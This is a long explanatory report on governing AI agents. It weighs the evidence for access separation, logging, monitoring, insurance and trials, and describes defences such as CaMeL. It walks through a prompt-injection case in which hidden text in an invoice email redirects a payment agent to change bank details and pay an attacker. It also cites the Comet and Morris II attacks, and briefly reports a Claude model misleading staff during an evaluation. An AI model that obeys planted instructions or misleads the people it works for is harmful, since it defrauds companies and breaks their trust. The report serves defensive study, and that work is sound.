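# Governance of AI Agents: Which Practices the Evidence Supports and Which Still Need Institutions

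## What is an AI agent, and which governance measures have been proposed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited supervision. For example, an agent can search a train timetable, pick a train and buy the ticket, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about train times. Companies now sell agents that write and run code, operate a web browser, deal with customers and process business paperwork. The governance of AI agents covers the technical controls, company procedures and legal rules meant to prevent these systems from doing harm and to hold someone responsible when they do. Researchers and companies have proposed many such measures since 2023. The strength of the evidence for them varies widely, and some cannot work until outside bodies such as auditors, standards organisations or insurers help carry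 them out.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions from computer science and finds autonomy in all of them. The paper's own account adds efficacy (how far the system affects the world), the complexity of its goals, and generality. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, with no clear line between agents and other AI systems. Counting or regulating agents still requires a cutoff. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of products on the market, includes only systems that can reliably take at least three actions in a row without step-by-step instructions and can change things on a computer as well as read them.

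### How an agent acts

Most current agents are built around a language model, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text, but can do little else on its own. Developers therefore add software, usually called scaffolding, that gives the model its instructions, stores notes from earlier steps and connects it to tools such as a mailbox, a database, a web browser or a payment service. Many tools require a credential, such as a password or an access key, which limits what the agent can do with them. If a database key permits only reading, the agent cannot use it to alter a record, whatever text the model produces.

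A tool call is a single request by an agent to outside software, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. The scaffolding first sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a short structured text that names a tool, such as the payment service, and fills in the details, such as a supplier number and an amount. The scaffolding then attaches the credential and passes the request to the tool, which carries it out and returns a result. The scaffolding adds that result to the model's input, and the model picks the next step. No person has to take part at any point. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls the resulting sequence an execution path, and reports paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands.

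The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it tasks. One company often fills more than one role. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI trains the model behind a scheduling assistant and runs the infrastructure that links it to tools. OpenAI is then the developer, and it shares the deployer's role with the firm that builds the app. The user is the customer who wants a meeting arranged.

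When something goes wrong, these overlaps let each party blame the others. The same paper gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan instead. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping themselves, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase. The white paper proposes an agreed baseline of good practice for every party, so that people can see who fell short of it after an accident.

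### An invoice and a hidden instruction

Suppose a company deploys an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads supplier email, looks up supplier records and may pay up to €5,000 without approval. It can also edit the records, because suppliers sometimes move or change banks. An email arrives with an ordinary-looking invoice for €4,800. Below the invoice, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number before paying. A clerk who opened the email would not notice the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the text.

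This attack is called prompt injection. Someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. The attack is possible because the company's instructions and the supplier's email reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the email purely as information. If the agent follows the planted sentence, it looks up the supplier, changes the account number and sends the money to the attacker. Its permissions allow all of these calls, and the sum is under the limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that the significance of a step for governance depends on the steps before it. A payment of €4,800 is routine on its own, but it should raise concern if it comes seconds after an emailed change of bank details.

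Security researchers have found this weakness in real products. Staufer and colleagues describe several discoveries from 2025 in Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, including that it could treat malicious text on a web page as a command. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes an experimental worm, Morris II, in its field guide *AI Agent Governance* (2025). The worm spread between AI email assistants through a prompt that each assistant passed on to the next.

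### Why action changes the problem

Harm from a chatbot usually passes through a person, who has to run the faulty code or act on the bad advice and so has at least a chance to notice the mistake. With an agent there may be no such person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices. In the invoice case, the money is gone before anyone has read the model's output. Reviewing that output at the end of the day might help to recover the payment, but preventing the loss requires a check before the tool call.

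Long tasks are more likely to fail because small failure rates compound, as Shavit and colleagues note. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) opens with a routine evaluation, not a stress test, in which Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, managed a simple commercial task. Claude did the job badly, repeatedly attempted things it couldn't do, and misled company staff.

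### Three lists of proposals

The OpenAI white paper contains the earliest of the three lists. It sets out seven practices, here with what each might mean for the invoice agent:

1. Evaluating suitability for the task: the company tries the agent on realistic invoices before relying on it.
2. Constraining the action space and requiring approval: some actions are off limits, and others wait for a human.
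3. Setting default behaviours: the developer trains the model to prefer the least disruptive action and to ask when the request is unclear.
4. Legibility: staff can see a ledger of the agent's actions and the reasoning that the model wrote down.
5. Automatic monitoring: a second AI system checks the first.
6. Attributability: the agent carries an identifier that leads back to an accountable person or company.
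7. Interruptibility: the user can always shut the agent down in an orderly way.

Shavit and colleagues list open questions about each practice and say the whole set is insufficient even for the AI systems of 2023. They also acknowledge that none of the seven practices covers securing an agent against hijacking, a gap that bears directly on the invoice case. Several of the practices would still limit the damage. Requiring a person to approve changes to bank details would probably have caught the problem in that case, if the approver had enough context to see it.

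The following year, Chan and colleagues assessed a narrower list of measures for visibility, meaning information about who uses agents, where, why and how. The list has three measures: agent identifiers, which show other parties that an agent is involved in an exchange, and perhaps which one; real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks bad behaviour as it happens; and activity logs, which preserve inputs and outputs for later investigation. They separate monitoring from logging for privacy reasons, since a deployer can monitor an agent without storing what it did. They call for more research on feasibility and side effects rather than immediate adoption. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other co-authors, expands on agent identifiers by adding ways to tie an agent to a legal identity and to certify claims about it, such as which tools it can access.

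The IAPS guide, *AI Agent Governance*, covers the widest range of measures and groups them by intended result under five headings. Alignment measures aim to make an agent's behaviour match the intentions of the person it serves. Control measures aim to keep the agent within set limits, for example through shutdown mechanisms or the means to reverse its actions. Visibility is much the same idea as in the 2024 paper. Security and robustness covers protection against attackers, which OpenAI's list left out, with measures such as access controls and tests of how the agent holds up under attack. It also includes sandboxing, which means running the agent in an environment cut off from other systems; the OpenAI paper had already suggested this as a way to constrain an agent's actions. Societal integration includes liability rules and fair access to agents. In April 2025, the guide described many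 of the proposals as "theoretical concepts rather than tested solutions".

Since then, Singapore's government, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and others have published some official guidance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) recommends this guidance to organisations that deploy agents. It still describes the governance of even a single agent as unsolved, with researchers often unable to agree on how to characterise failures or how often they occur.

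The three lists overlap heavily, and most of their contents fit under seven measures.

| Measure | Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access separation: dividing permissions so that no single agent or credential can complete a harmful action alone | Constrained action space | Not a separate item | Access controls, sandboxing, limits on tools |
| Audit logging | Legibility | Activity logs | Activity logging |
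| Human approval, stop controls and automatic monitoring | Approval, monitoring, interruptibility | Real-time monitoring | Shutdown and interruption |
| Verifiable identity and authority | Attributability | Agent identifiers | Agent IDs |
| Testing and auditing by outsiders | Evaluation, mainly by deployer or user | Not a separate item | Evaluations and robustness testing |
| Incident reporting and investigation | Not a separate item | A use for logs and identifiers | Not a separate item |
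| Liability and insurance | Background to the whole list | Not a separate item | Liability regimes |

The table leaves out default behaviours and most of the measures IAPS classes as alignment, because they work by changing the model and belong to a separate field of research. A company can adopt the first three measures largely by itself, but the other four depend on outside parties: a bank that recognises the agent's identifier, a tester with access, a body that collects incident reports, and a court or insurer.

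### How much was in use at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues published the fullest public count of AI agents. They screened 95 candidates and kept 30 widely used general-purpose agents: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own workflows. They filled in 45 fields for each, or 1,350 in all, using only public information up to 31 December 2025, and ran no experiments on the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

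The team found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for 9 of the 30 agents, and of third-party testing for 3. It found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20; four others act autonomously but have no documented stop option. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically so that a website could check where they came from. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields (56%), compared with 17% for the survey as a whole.

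Enterprise platforms, where a company would most likely build an invoice agent, had the largest share of blank safety entries, 69 of 104. Seven of the 13 platforms describe guardrails that the customer can set up but no sandboxing or containment. Several can start an agent when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, and let it run to the end with no human involved, which is how the invoice agent works.

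Controls missing from the Index may still exist. The Index uses "none found" when a search of public sources turned up nothing, and "none" only when absence is confirmed. A company may isolate its agents or pay for outside tests without publishing anything about it, so the count of 9 agents with documented sandboxing is best treated as a minimum. The counts can also overstate how well agents are controlled, because a documented stop button counts as a stop control whether or not it halts the agent in time. The survey excluded agents that companies build for internal use and agents for a single specialised domain.

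The figures are also getting old. In July 2026, the project's website still presented the 2025 edition and listed no successor (AI Agent Index, *Further Details*). Of the 30 agents, 24 were launched or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025, so a new count might look quite different.

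## What counts as evidence that a governance measure works?

The evidence on whether a control prevents harm, as opposed to whether a developer offers it, comes in four grades.

The strongest grade is outcome evidence, meaning measurements which show that a measure reduced real losses or incidents, or changed real behaviour in a field experiment, such as those researchers have run on audits. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of research on security controls, cites an example from Microsoft business accounts. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, reduced the risk of compromise by 99% on real accounts facing real attackers.

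Test evidence comes from experiments on agents in a laboratory or on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). For example, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C reports Microsoft's finding that marking outside text as data makes prompt injection harder. Such a result holds outside the laboratory only if real attackers use methods similar to those tested.

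Feasibility evidence shows that someone can build and run a measure at acceptable cost, but not that the measure reduces harm. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) describes how several real organisations used a risk-scoring method. Their scores improved, but the paper acknowledges that the design guarantees this, because the recommended actions directly change the inputs to the score. The exercise still shows that organisations can use the method.

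The lowest grade, argument only, covers reasoning or analogy with no test of the measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that insurance for AI will develop much as insurance against cyberattacks did, but faster, because insurers can learn from that history. Its loss figures come from cyber insurers, so the prediction for AI rests on analogy, though it may still be right. A mathematical proof that an agent's software blocks some action also counts as argument until someone tests the software, because the real system may not match the mathematical one. Woods and Seymour cite earlier work on security proofs that failed in practice for this reason.

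The grades rank kinds of evidence, not the quality of individual studies, and a careless outcome study can mislead more than a careful laboratory test. But tests can miss effects that appear only in use. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from office work. Test scores might lead an organisation to expect generative AI to raise productivity, but a field study found that workers were handling several AI tasks at once and had more intense and fragmented days.

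### Proof and institutions can come apart

A measure is institution-dependent if it works only with the support of bodies outside the deploying organisation, such as standards bodies, auditors, insurers or courts. The same measure may need that support in one setting but not in another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company can log everything its own agents do, but when they interact with a supplier's agent, it needs the supplier's consent to see that agent's logs. On the open internet, the company may not know whom to ask for consent.

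Some measures are technically sound but lack the institutions to make them useful. Cryptographic signatures are an old and reliable technology, but an online shop gains little from checking them when few agents sign their web requests. In Staufer and colleagues' survey, only one of 30 agents did. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that cost, integration and organisational capacity can delay or prevent adoption even where a fix exists.

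The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme sets out basic security controls that firms must adopt to win certain public contracts. To test the controls, researchers in 2019 invented four companies and drew 200 real software vulnerabilities at random. Of the 137 that could have affected the companies, the controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5%. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be well below that. The analysis assumed that companies install updates promptly, but they often don't. Real attackers also choose their targets rather than picking them at random, and only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

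Software updating has both evidence that it works and institutions that support it. US agencies pay for a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, a centre that helps software makers respond to them, and a list of those attackers are using. Woods and Seymour think this public support may partly explain why fast updating appears so effective in the data.

### Adoption, expert agreement and standards

Companies adopt controls for many reasons besides proven effect, including insurers' demands. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cyber insurance. Insurers' demands came largely from expert opinion. According to *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (Marsh McLennan, 2023), specialists at the company's insurance broker, Marsh, picked out 12 key controls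 that are now a minimum requirement for cover. Wide adoption of a control and expert agreement on it may therefore not be independent evidence that it works.

Expert opinion is also a poor way to tell which measures work better than others. In *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (2021), Axon, Erola and colleagues asked 30 security practitioners to rate the 20 controls in a widely used standard. Most respondents who took a view rated every one of the 20 effective or very effective, so the ratings don't help a company that can afford only five to choose among them. The controls rated higher were, if anything, slightly less common in practice, though the correlation was weak and the sample small. Axon and colleagues suggest that practitioners may rate controls more highly when they have used them less and so have not seen them fail.

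A measure's inclusion in a standard adds little evidence that it works, since a standard mostly records what experts agreed on when they wrote it. For agents, that agreement is recent and comes partly from people with commercial interests. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. One co-author helped found a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market. RAND, the research institute that employed several co-authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. Even an unbiased ranking would show only that experts want these frameworks built, which leaves open whether they work.

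### When does evidence about people and software apply to agents?

Much of the evidence for access controls and logs concerns human staff and ordinary software. To judge whether it applies to agents, we need to know why the measure worked and whether the same cause is present. A read-only database key prevents both clerks and agents from changing data, because the database enforces the restriction. A log that deters a clerk from fraud works because the clerk fears dismissal. An agent has no job to lose, so we need separate evidence that logs deter agents.

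*Knowledge Activation* (2026) makes a similar argument about software development. Companies designed access lists, approval gates and audit logs for people, who are also restrained by judgment, social norms and professional accountability. Agents need those limits stated explicitly, but they rarely are. The paper cites a study of 2,303 agent instruction files, only 14.5% of which specified security and governance constraints.

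Evidence about overseeing people also transfers less well to agents because agents act faster. A weekly review of payments may catch a dishonest clerk who steals small sums over several months, but an agent could make hundreds of bad payments before the first review. Evidence that monitoring limited slow human fraud therefore only weakly supports monitoring an agent at the same intervals, though it may still support faster, automatic checks.

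The fix for SQL injection is the clearest case of a software remedy that fails to carry over to AI agents. In this nearly 30-year-old attack, someone enters database commands in an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database in a form that the database can never treat as a command, and the attack is now rare. Prompt injection similarly manipulates a language model through text, but David C argues that it may never have an equivalent fix, because the model has no separate channel for data. David C therefore recommends limits outside the model. For example, an agent should have no more privileges than a stranger while reading that stranger's email. Evidence about such controls transfers better because they do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

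Splitting a task between two employees protects a company partly because two people seldom fall for the same trick, but two copies of one model might. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 5% of fraudulent changes to bank details. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Two copies of the same model might miss exactly the same cases, in which case the second check adds nothing and the figure stays at 5%. Real pairs of checkers probably fall somewhere in between, but findings about pairs of people are no reason to expect 0.25% from pairs of agents.

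Researchers can have an agent process the same invoice a thousand times with small variations, so direct tests can replace some of the borrowed evidence. But the results may not last. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that later ones may lack.

### What the security data show

Woods and Seymour provide the best summary of outcome evidence on security controls, but none of that evidence concerns AI agents. They gathered studies from universities, insurers and security companies, and kept those in which the data came from real systems facing real attackers, the suspected cause was a security control, and the outcome mattered to the organisation as a whole. After they discarded studies from before 2017, 18 remained, 11 of them from industry. From these they extracted 128 variables, each with a figure for its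 link to security outcomes. Because the studies' methods differed too much for direct comparison, Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top within their own study.

Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, ranked first. Typical steps, known as hardening, are closing unused network ports and enforcing secure settings. The speed of installing security updates ranked second. In one insurer's data, organisations running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to file a claim. Part of the attack surface comes from a company's size, and the company cannot reduce that part without doing less business. Among web-hosting providers, the number of addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and tens of security indicators explained only a further 3%.

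Access and monitoring controls, the controls most similar to access separation and audit logging, were found to be helpful but little studied. Marsh McLennan's study ranked access management second of eleven controls, endpoint monitoring (which watches individual computers) third, and logging fourth. An IBM study of what reduces the cost of a data breach ranked access management only twelfth, but linked all four kinds of monitoring it examined to lower costs. Researchers can scan a company's public-facing systems from outside, but they need its cooperation to see internal controls. Woods and Seymour call this the searchlight effect, and they caution against reading much into the absence of findings about a control.

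None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and most only compared organisations that had a control with organisations that lacked it. Well-run companies tend to have many controls at once, so researchers can mistake the effects of good management for the effect of a single control. For example, among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without. MFA has no obvious effect on a company's ability to restore its files, so a more likely explanation is that companies with MFA were better prepared in general. The bias can also make controls look less effective than they are, since banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because criminals target them.

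The review's main puzzle is that MFA protected individual accounts almost completely but had the weakest effect of the eleven controls in Marsh McLennan's comparison of whole organisations. Patchy rollout may explain the difference, or the larger companies in Marsh's data may face more capable attackers. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, and they find no support for laws that mandate specific controls.

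### The Marsh McLennan study

Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a long security questionnaire with US insurance data from November 2020 to November 2021. The data included both paid claims and notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each control it calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = probability of an incident without the control ÷ probability of an incident with it

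If 10% of companies without a control had an incident, and 5% of companies with it, the signal strength would be 2.

| Control | Signal strength | Share of companies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security operations centre with alerts and monitoring | 2.19 | 88% |
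| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The top figure compares the 96% of companies that had hardening tools with the 4% that did not. In a sample of 1,000, only 40 companies would lack the tools, and a company without such a common control probably has other weaknesses. The last two rows also suggest confounding. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet a target of fixing critical flaws within a week has a weaker signal than the same target for high-severity flaws. Only a quarter of companies set a one-week target for high-severity flaws, and those are probably the most diligent companies in the sample. Marsh McLennan analyzed each control without adjusting for the others.

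The study is one of the 18 studies Woods and Seymour draw on and supplies much of what they report on access and monitoring, so it is not an independent check on their findings. Marsh McLennan also has a commercial interest, because it earns money by arranging insurance and advising on risk, and its report presents the findings as a way for clients to look better to insurers. However, the top result contradicted insurers' preference for endpoint security, MFA and management of privileged accounts. Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that routine maintenance did better in industry data than products that someone could sell.

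A 2025 update raises the same doubts about cause. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies which regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. Rehearsals mainly help after a breach. Marsh believes they encourage better security in general, but it is just as plausible that careful companies both rehearse more and suffer fewer breaches. Such comparisons are also getting harder to make. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of companies with a target for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% between 2023 and 2025, which leaves few companies without one to compare.

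In *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to US insurance regulators, Seymour and Woods (2024) note that correlation is enough for ordinary insurance pricing, but that an insurer needs to understand causes before it offers discounts for adopting a control. A company choosing controls for its agents also needs to understand causes. Seymour gave the presentation on behalf of Coalition, an insurer whose claims data appear in the review.

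### What better evidence about agents would require

A randomised trial separates the effect of a measure from the effect of good management, because chance decides who gets the measure. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats such trials as the only type of study it reviews that justifies causal claims about behaviour. For example, a company whose teams all use the same invoice agent could pick half of the teams by lottery, require human approval for changed bank details in those teams, and count wrong payments in each half.

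*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for running trials with AI. They concern trials that give some people access to an AI system and measure how their performance changes, but most of the advice would apply to a trial of a governance measure. Five principles underlie them:

- The outcome has to capture what matters. Wrong payments are a better measure than the number of times someone clicked "approve".
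- The comparison has to be fair. Researchers should fix the model version for the length of the trial and watch for teams that copy the measure without permission.
- The report has to state which people, tasks and systems the result covers. A single study is evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.
- The statistics have to be strong enough. For new causal claims the paper sets a significance threshold of 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05.
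- Other researchers have to be able to check the work, which requires a record of models, prompts and settings.

The statistical requirement is hard to meet when losses are rare. If 1% of deployments suffer a serious loss each year and a measure halves that rate, the standard formula gives about 4,700 deployments per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold, and about 7,900 at the stricter one. Few companies have that many. Companies could instead plant harmless fake attacks in live work, as security teams already do with phishing emails. If a measure cut the success rate of planted attacks from 20% to 10%, about 330 independent attempts per group would be enough at the stricter threshold. However, planted attacks may differ from real ones, which is the weakness of this design.

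Some companies will refuse to leave half their teams without a protection. In a stepped-wedge design, every team eventually gets the measure, but in random order, so the teams still waiting serve as the comparison. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* recommends this design for future studies of its own method, and it would also suit studies of agent governance.

Where trials are impossible, evaluators need to compare incident counts with a measure of use. If incidents double while the number of agent tasks grows fivefold, the rate per task has fallen by 60%. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found in its case study of chatbots and self-harm that estimated harm rose but use rose much faster.

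Little of this research exists yet. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants. One interviewee, a policy manager, said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Researchers in every discipline valued such studies more than they carried them out, and they wanted field studies more than laboratory ones. The sample came mainly from one conference, and the interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in this work than most researchers. Respondents said the biggest obstacle was lack of time, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had to abandon a study of people working with AI that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000.

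## Does separating access limit the damage an agent can do?

Separating access can prevent a theft even after an attacker has fooled the model, because ordinary software enforces the limit and the model cannot change it. Benchmark tests strongly support this, but evidence from real deployments is scarce. Restricted agents in those tests finished fewer tasks than unrestricted ones, in one comparison less than half as many.

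### Least privilege, separation of duty and the confused deputy

The main principles are older than language models. By 1975, computer scientists were advising that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, a principle called least privilege. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also makes improper use of permissions less likely and leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse. They also recommended separation of privilege, which requires two keys for a sensitive action, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different people or programs hold the keys, deceiving one of them is not enough to get the action approved. Their advice to designers was also to make the system refuse any request that no rule allows. If a designer forgets to permit something, a user soon complains about the refusal, whereas a forgotten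 prohibition can go unnoticed.

Accountants apply a similar idea to staff and call it separation of duty. One clerk prepares a payment voucher and another issues the cheque, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that business software should enforce this rule. A clerk may still do both jobs, as long as they never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. Under an equivalent rule for agents, an agent that had changed a supplier's bank details could not make the next payment to that supplier.

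Permissions can also go wrong when a program acts for several parties at once. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in the directory that held both the compiler's usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. That user had no permission to overwrite the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

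Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the check for each new one. Tymshare then let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there.

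The invoice agent has the same problem as the compiler. The company authorizes it to edit records and make payments, but suppliers write some of the text it acts on. When the hidden sentence in the email leads the agent to change an account number, the database receives a request with a valid credential and cannot detect that a stranger prompted it.

### What accounting research has measured

Companies rely widely on separation of duty, but the evidence for it is indirect. Listed companies in the United States must disclose material weaknesses, which are flaws in financial controls that could let a serious error into the accounts. In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, Donelson, Ege and McInnis found a strong association between these weaknesses and the later discovery of fraud. In a matched comparison, 2.49% of companies with a material weakness later had a fraud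 come to light, compared with 0.92% of similar companies without one.

This is outcome evidence, because it concerns real frauds, but the companies with weak controls were not chosen at random and may have differed from the others in other ways. Donelson and colleagues considered whether weak controls give managers the opportunity to commit fraud or are simply a sign of managers who care little about honest reporting, and found support for the first explanation. But the association held only for weaknesses in company-wide controls, not in controls over particular processes. A rule that two people must handle each payment is usually a control over a particular process. The study also concerns false financial reports, which are a different kind of fraud from a clerk stealing through false invoices.

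Other research shows how often companies neglect the rule but doesn't measure how much the rule helps. In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Ge and McVay (2005) examined 261 companies that had disclosed at least one material weakness. Failure to separate duties was a common problem, and poor control usually went with too little spending on accounting. The sample included no companies with sound controls for comparison.

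Separation of duty is also known to be weak against collusion. *Internal Control Weaknesses That Contribute to Occupational Fraud* reports that people who commit fraud alone exploit missing controls, while groups benefit from the ability to override controls and from a poor example set by senior managers. This fits the theory, because separation of duty works by forcing a thief to find an accomplice and does little once the thief has one.

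For human staff, then, there is some outcome evidence that good controls in general reduce fraud, but little for separation of duty in particular. For agents, the accounting research provides only an argument. A clerk who looks for an accomplice risks being reported, but an attacker who has hidden an instruction in an email takes no extra risk if two agents read it instead of one. Agents from different companies may also make the same mistakes, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they surveyed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Splitting permissions is more promising than adding a second reader, because each agent's access stays limited however it interprets the email.

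### How to split the invoice agent's permissions

The theft is possible because one agent can read text from strangers, change the company's private supplier records, and send money outside the company. If it could not read supplier email, the hidden instruction would never reach it. If it could not change the records, it would pay the real supplier. If it could not send money, it could not complete the theft itself, but the false account number would still be in the database.

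Splitting access between agents can fail to prevent theft. Suppose a company has one agent read email and update records, and another pay invoices. Each agent now has fewer permissions, and the second never sees an email. A fraudulent email can still cause a theft if the first agent changes the account number on record and the second pays into that account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the general problem that actions can cause harm in combination even when each one was authorised.

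A better split keeps text from strangers away from both the bank details and the payment tool:

| Component | Reads supplier email | Changes bank details | Makes payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes | No | No |
| Payer | No | No | Up to €5,000, only to the account on file |
| Record editor | No | Only after a person has confirmed the change with the supplier | No |

The reader fills in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and the payer sees only the form. If the hidden instruction takes complete control of what the reader writes, the attacker can enter the wrong amount or the wrong supplier. But the form has no field for a bank account, so the money still goes to an account the company has on file, and an outside attacker gains nothing. The company might overpay a real supplier by a few thousand euros and have to ask for it back.

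The form has to be strict because a hidden instruction can reach the payer through a "notes" field that the payer is allowed to read. The split also protects the supplier list. An instruction to email the list to the attacker fails because the reader has neither the list nor an email tool.

The tools will enforce these limits, but it is harder to know whether the company has set the right ones. The company also has to set them by hand for every kind of task, which is tedious for a single invoice agent and impractical for a general assistant whose tasks change throughout the day.

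### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, sets new access limits for each request. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces CaMeL's design to Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models, only one of which reads untrusted material, and to older research on tracking how information flows through a program. CaMeL uses "capabilities" in a different sense from Hardy, to mean labels on data that record where the data came from and who may read it.

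Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from supplier 114. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planner model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account, make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
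3. The interpreter passes the email to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for the amount. The hidden instruction reaches this model and may corrupt its answer, but the answer never goes back to the planner as an instruction.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with its label. Anything the program calculates from that answer inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that inspects the call and the labels on its contents and then allows or blocks it.

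The hidden instruction fails because the planner wrote no step for changing bank details, and nothing in the email can add one. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to guarantee this, but they do not stop an attacker from corrupting a value that the program needs, so CaMeL also has labels and policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, analyzes a program that takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. Hidden text in the email can change the address, but not the subject or body of the message that the program sends. The address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can block the message.

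The protection therefore depends on how good the policy is. A sample rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if untrusted material has influenced the recipient or the amount. For the invoice agent, that rule would block the theft, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice, because the amount always comes from the supplier's email. A more useful rule would take the recipient only from the company's records and accept amounts of up to €5,000 from an email. Even this rule is safe only if the records are protected from changes that an email requests.

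### How CaMeL and Progent perform in tests

Most tests of these systems use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. Researchers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, then count how many tasks it completes and how many planted instructions achieve their goal. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks and that this result comes with a security argument. The argument gives a reason, based on CaMeL's design, to expect protection against attacks that the benchmark does not contain, as long as the policies are right.

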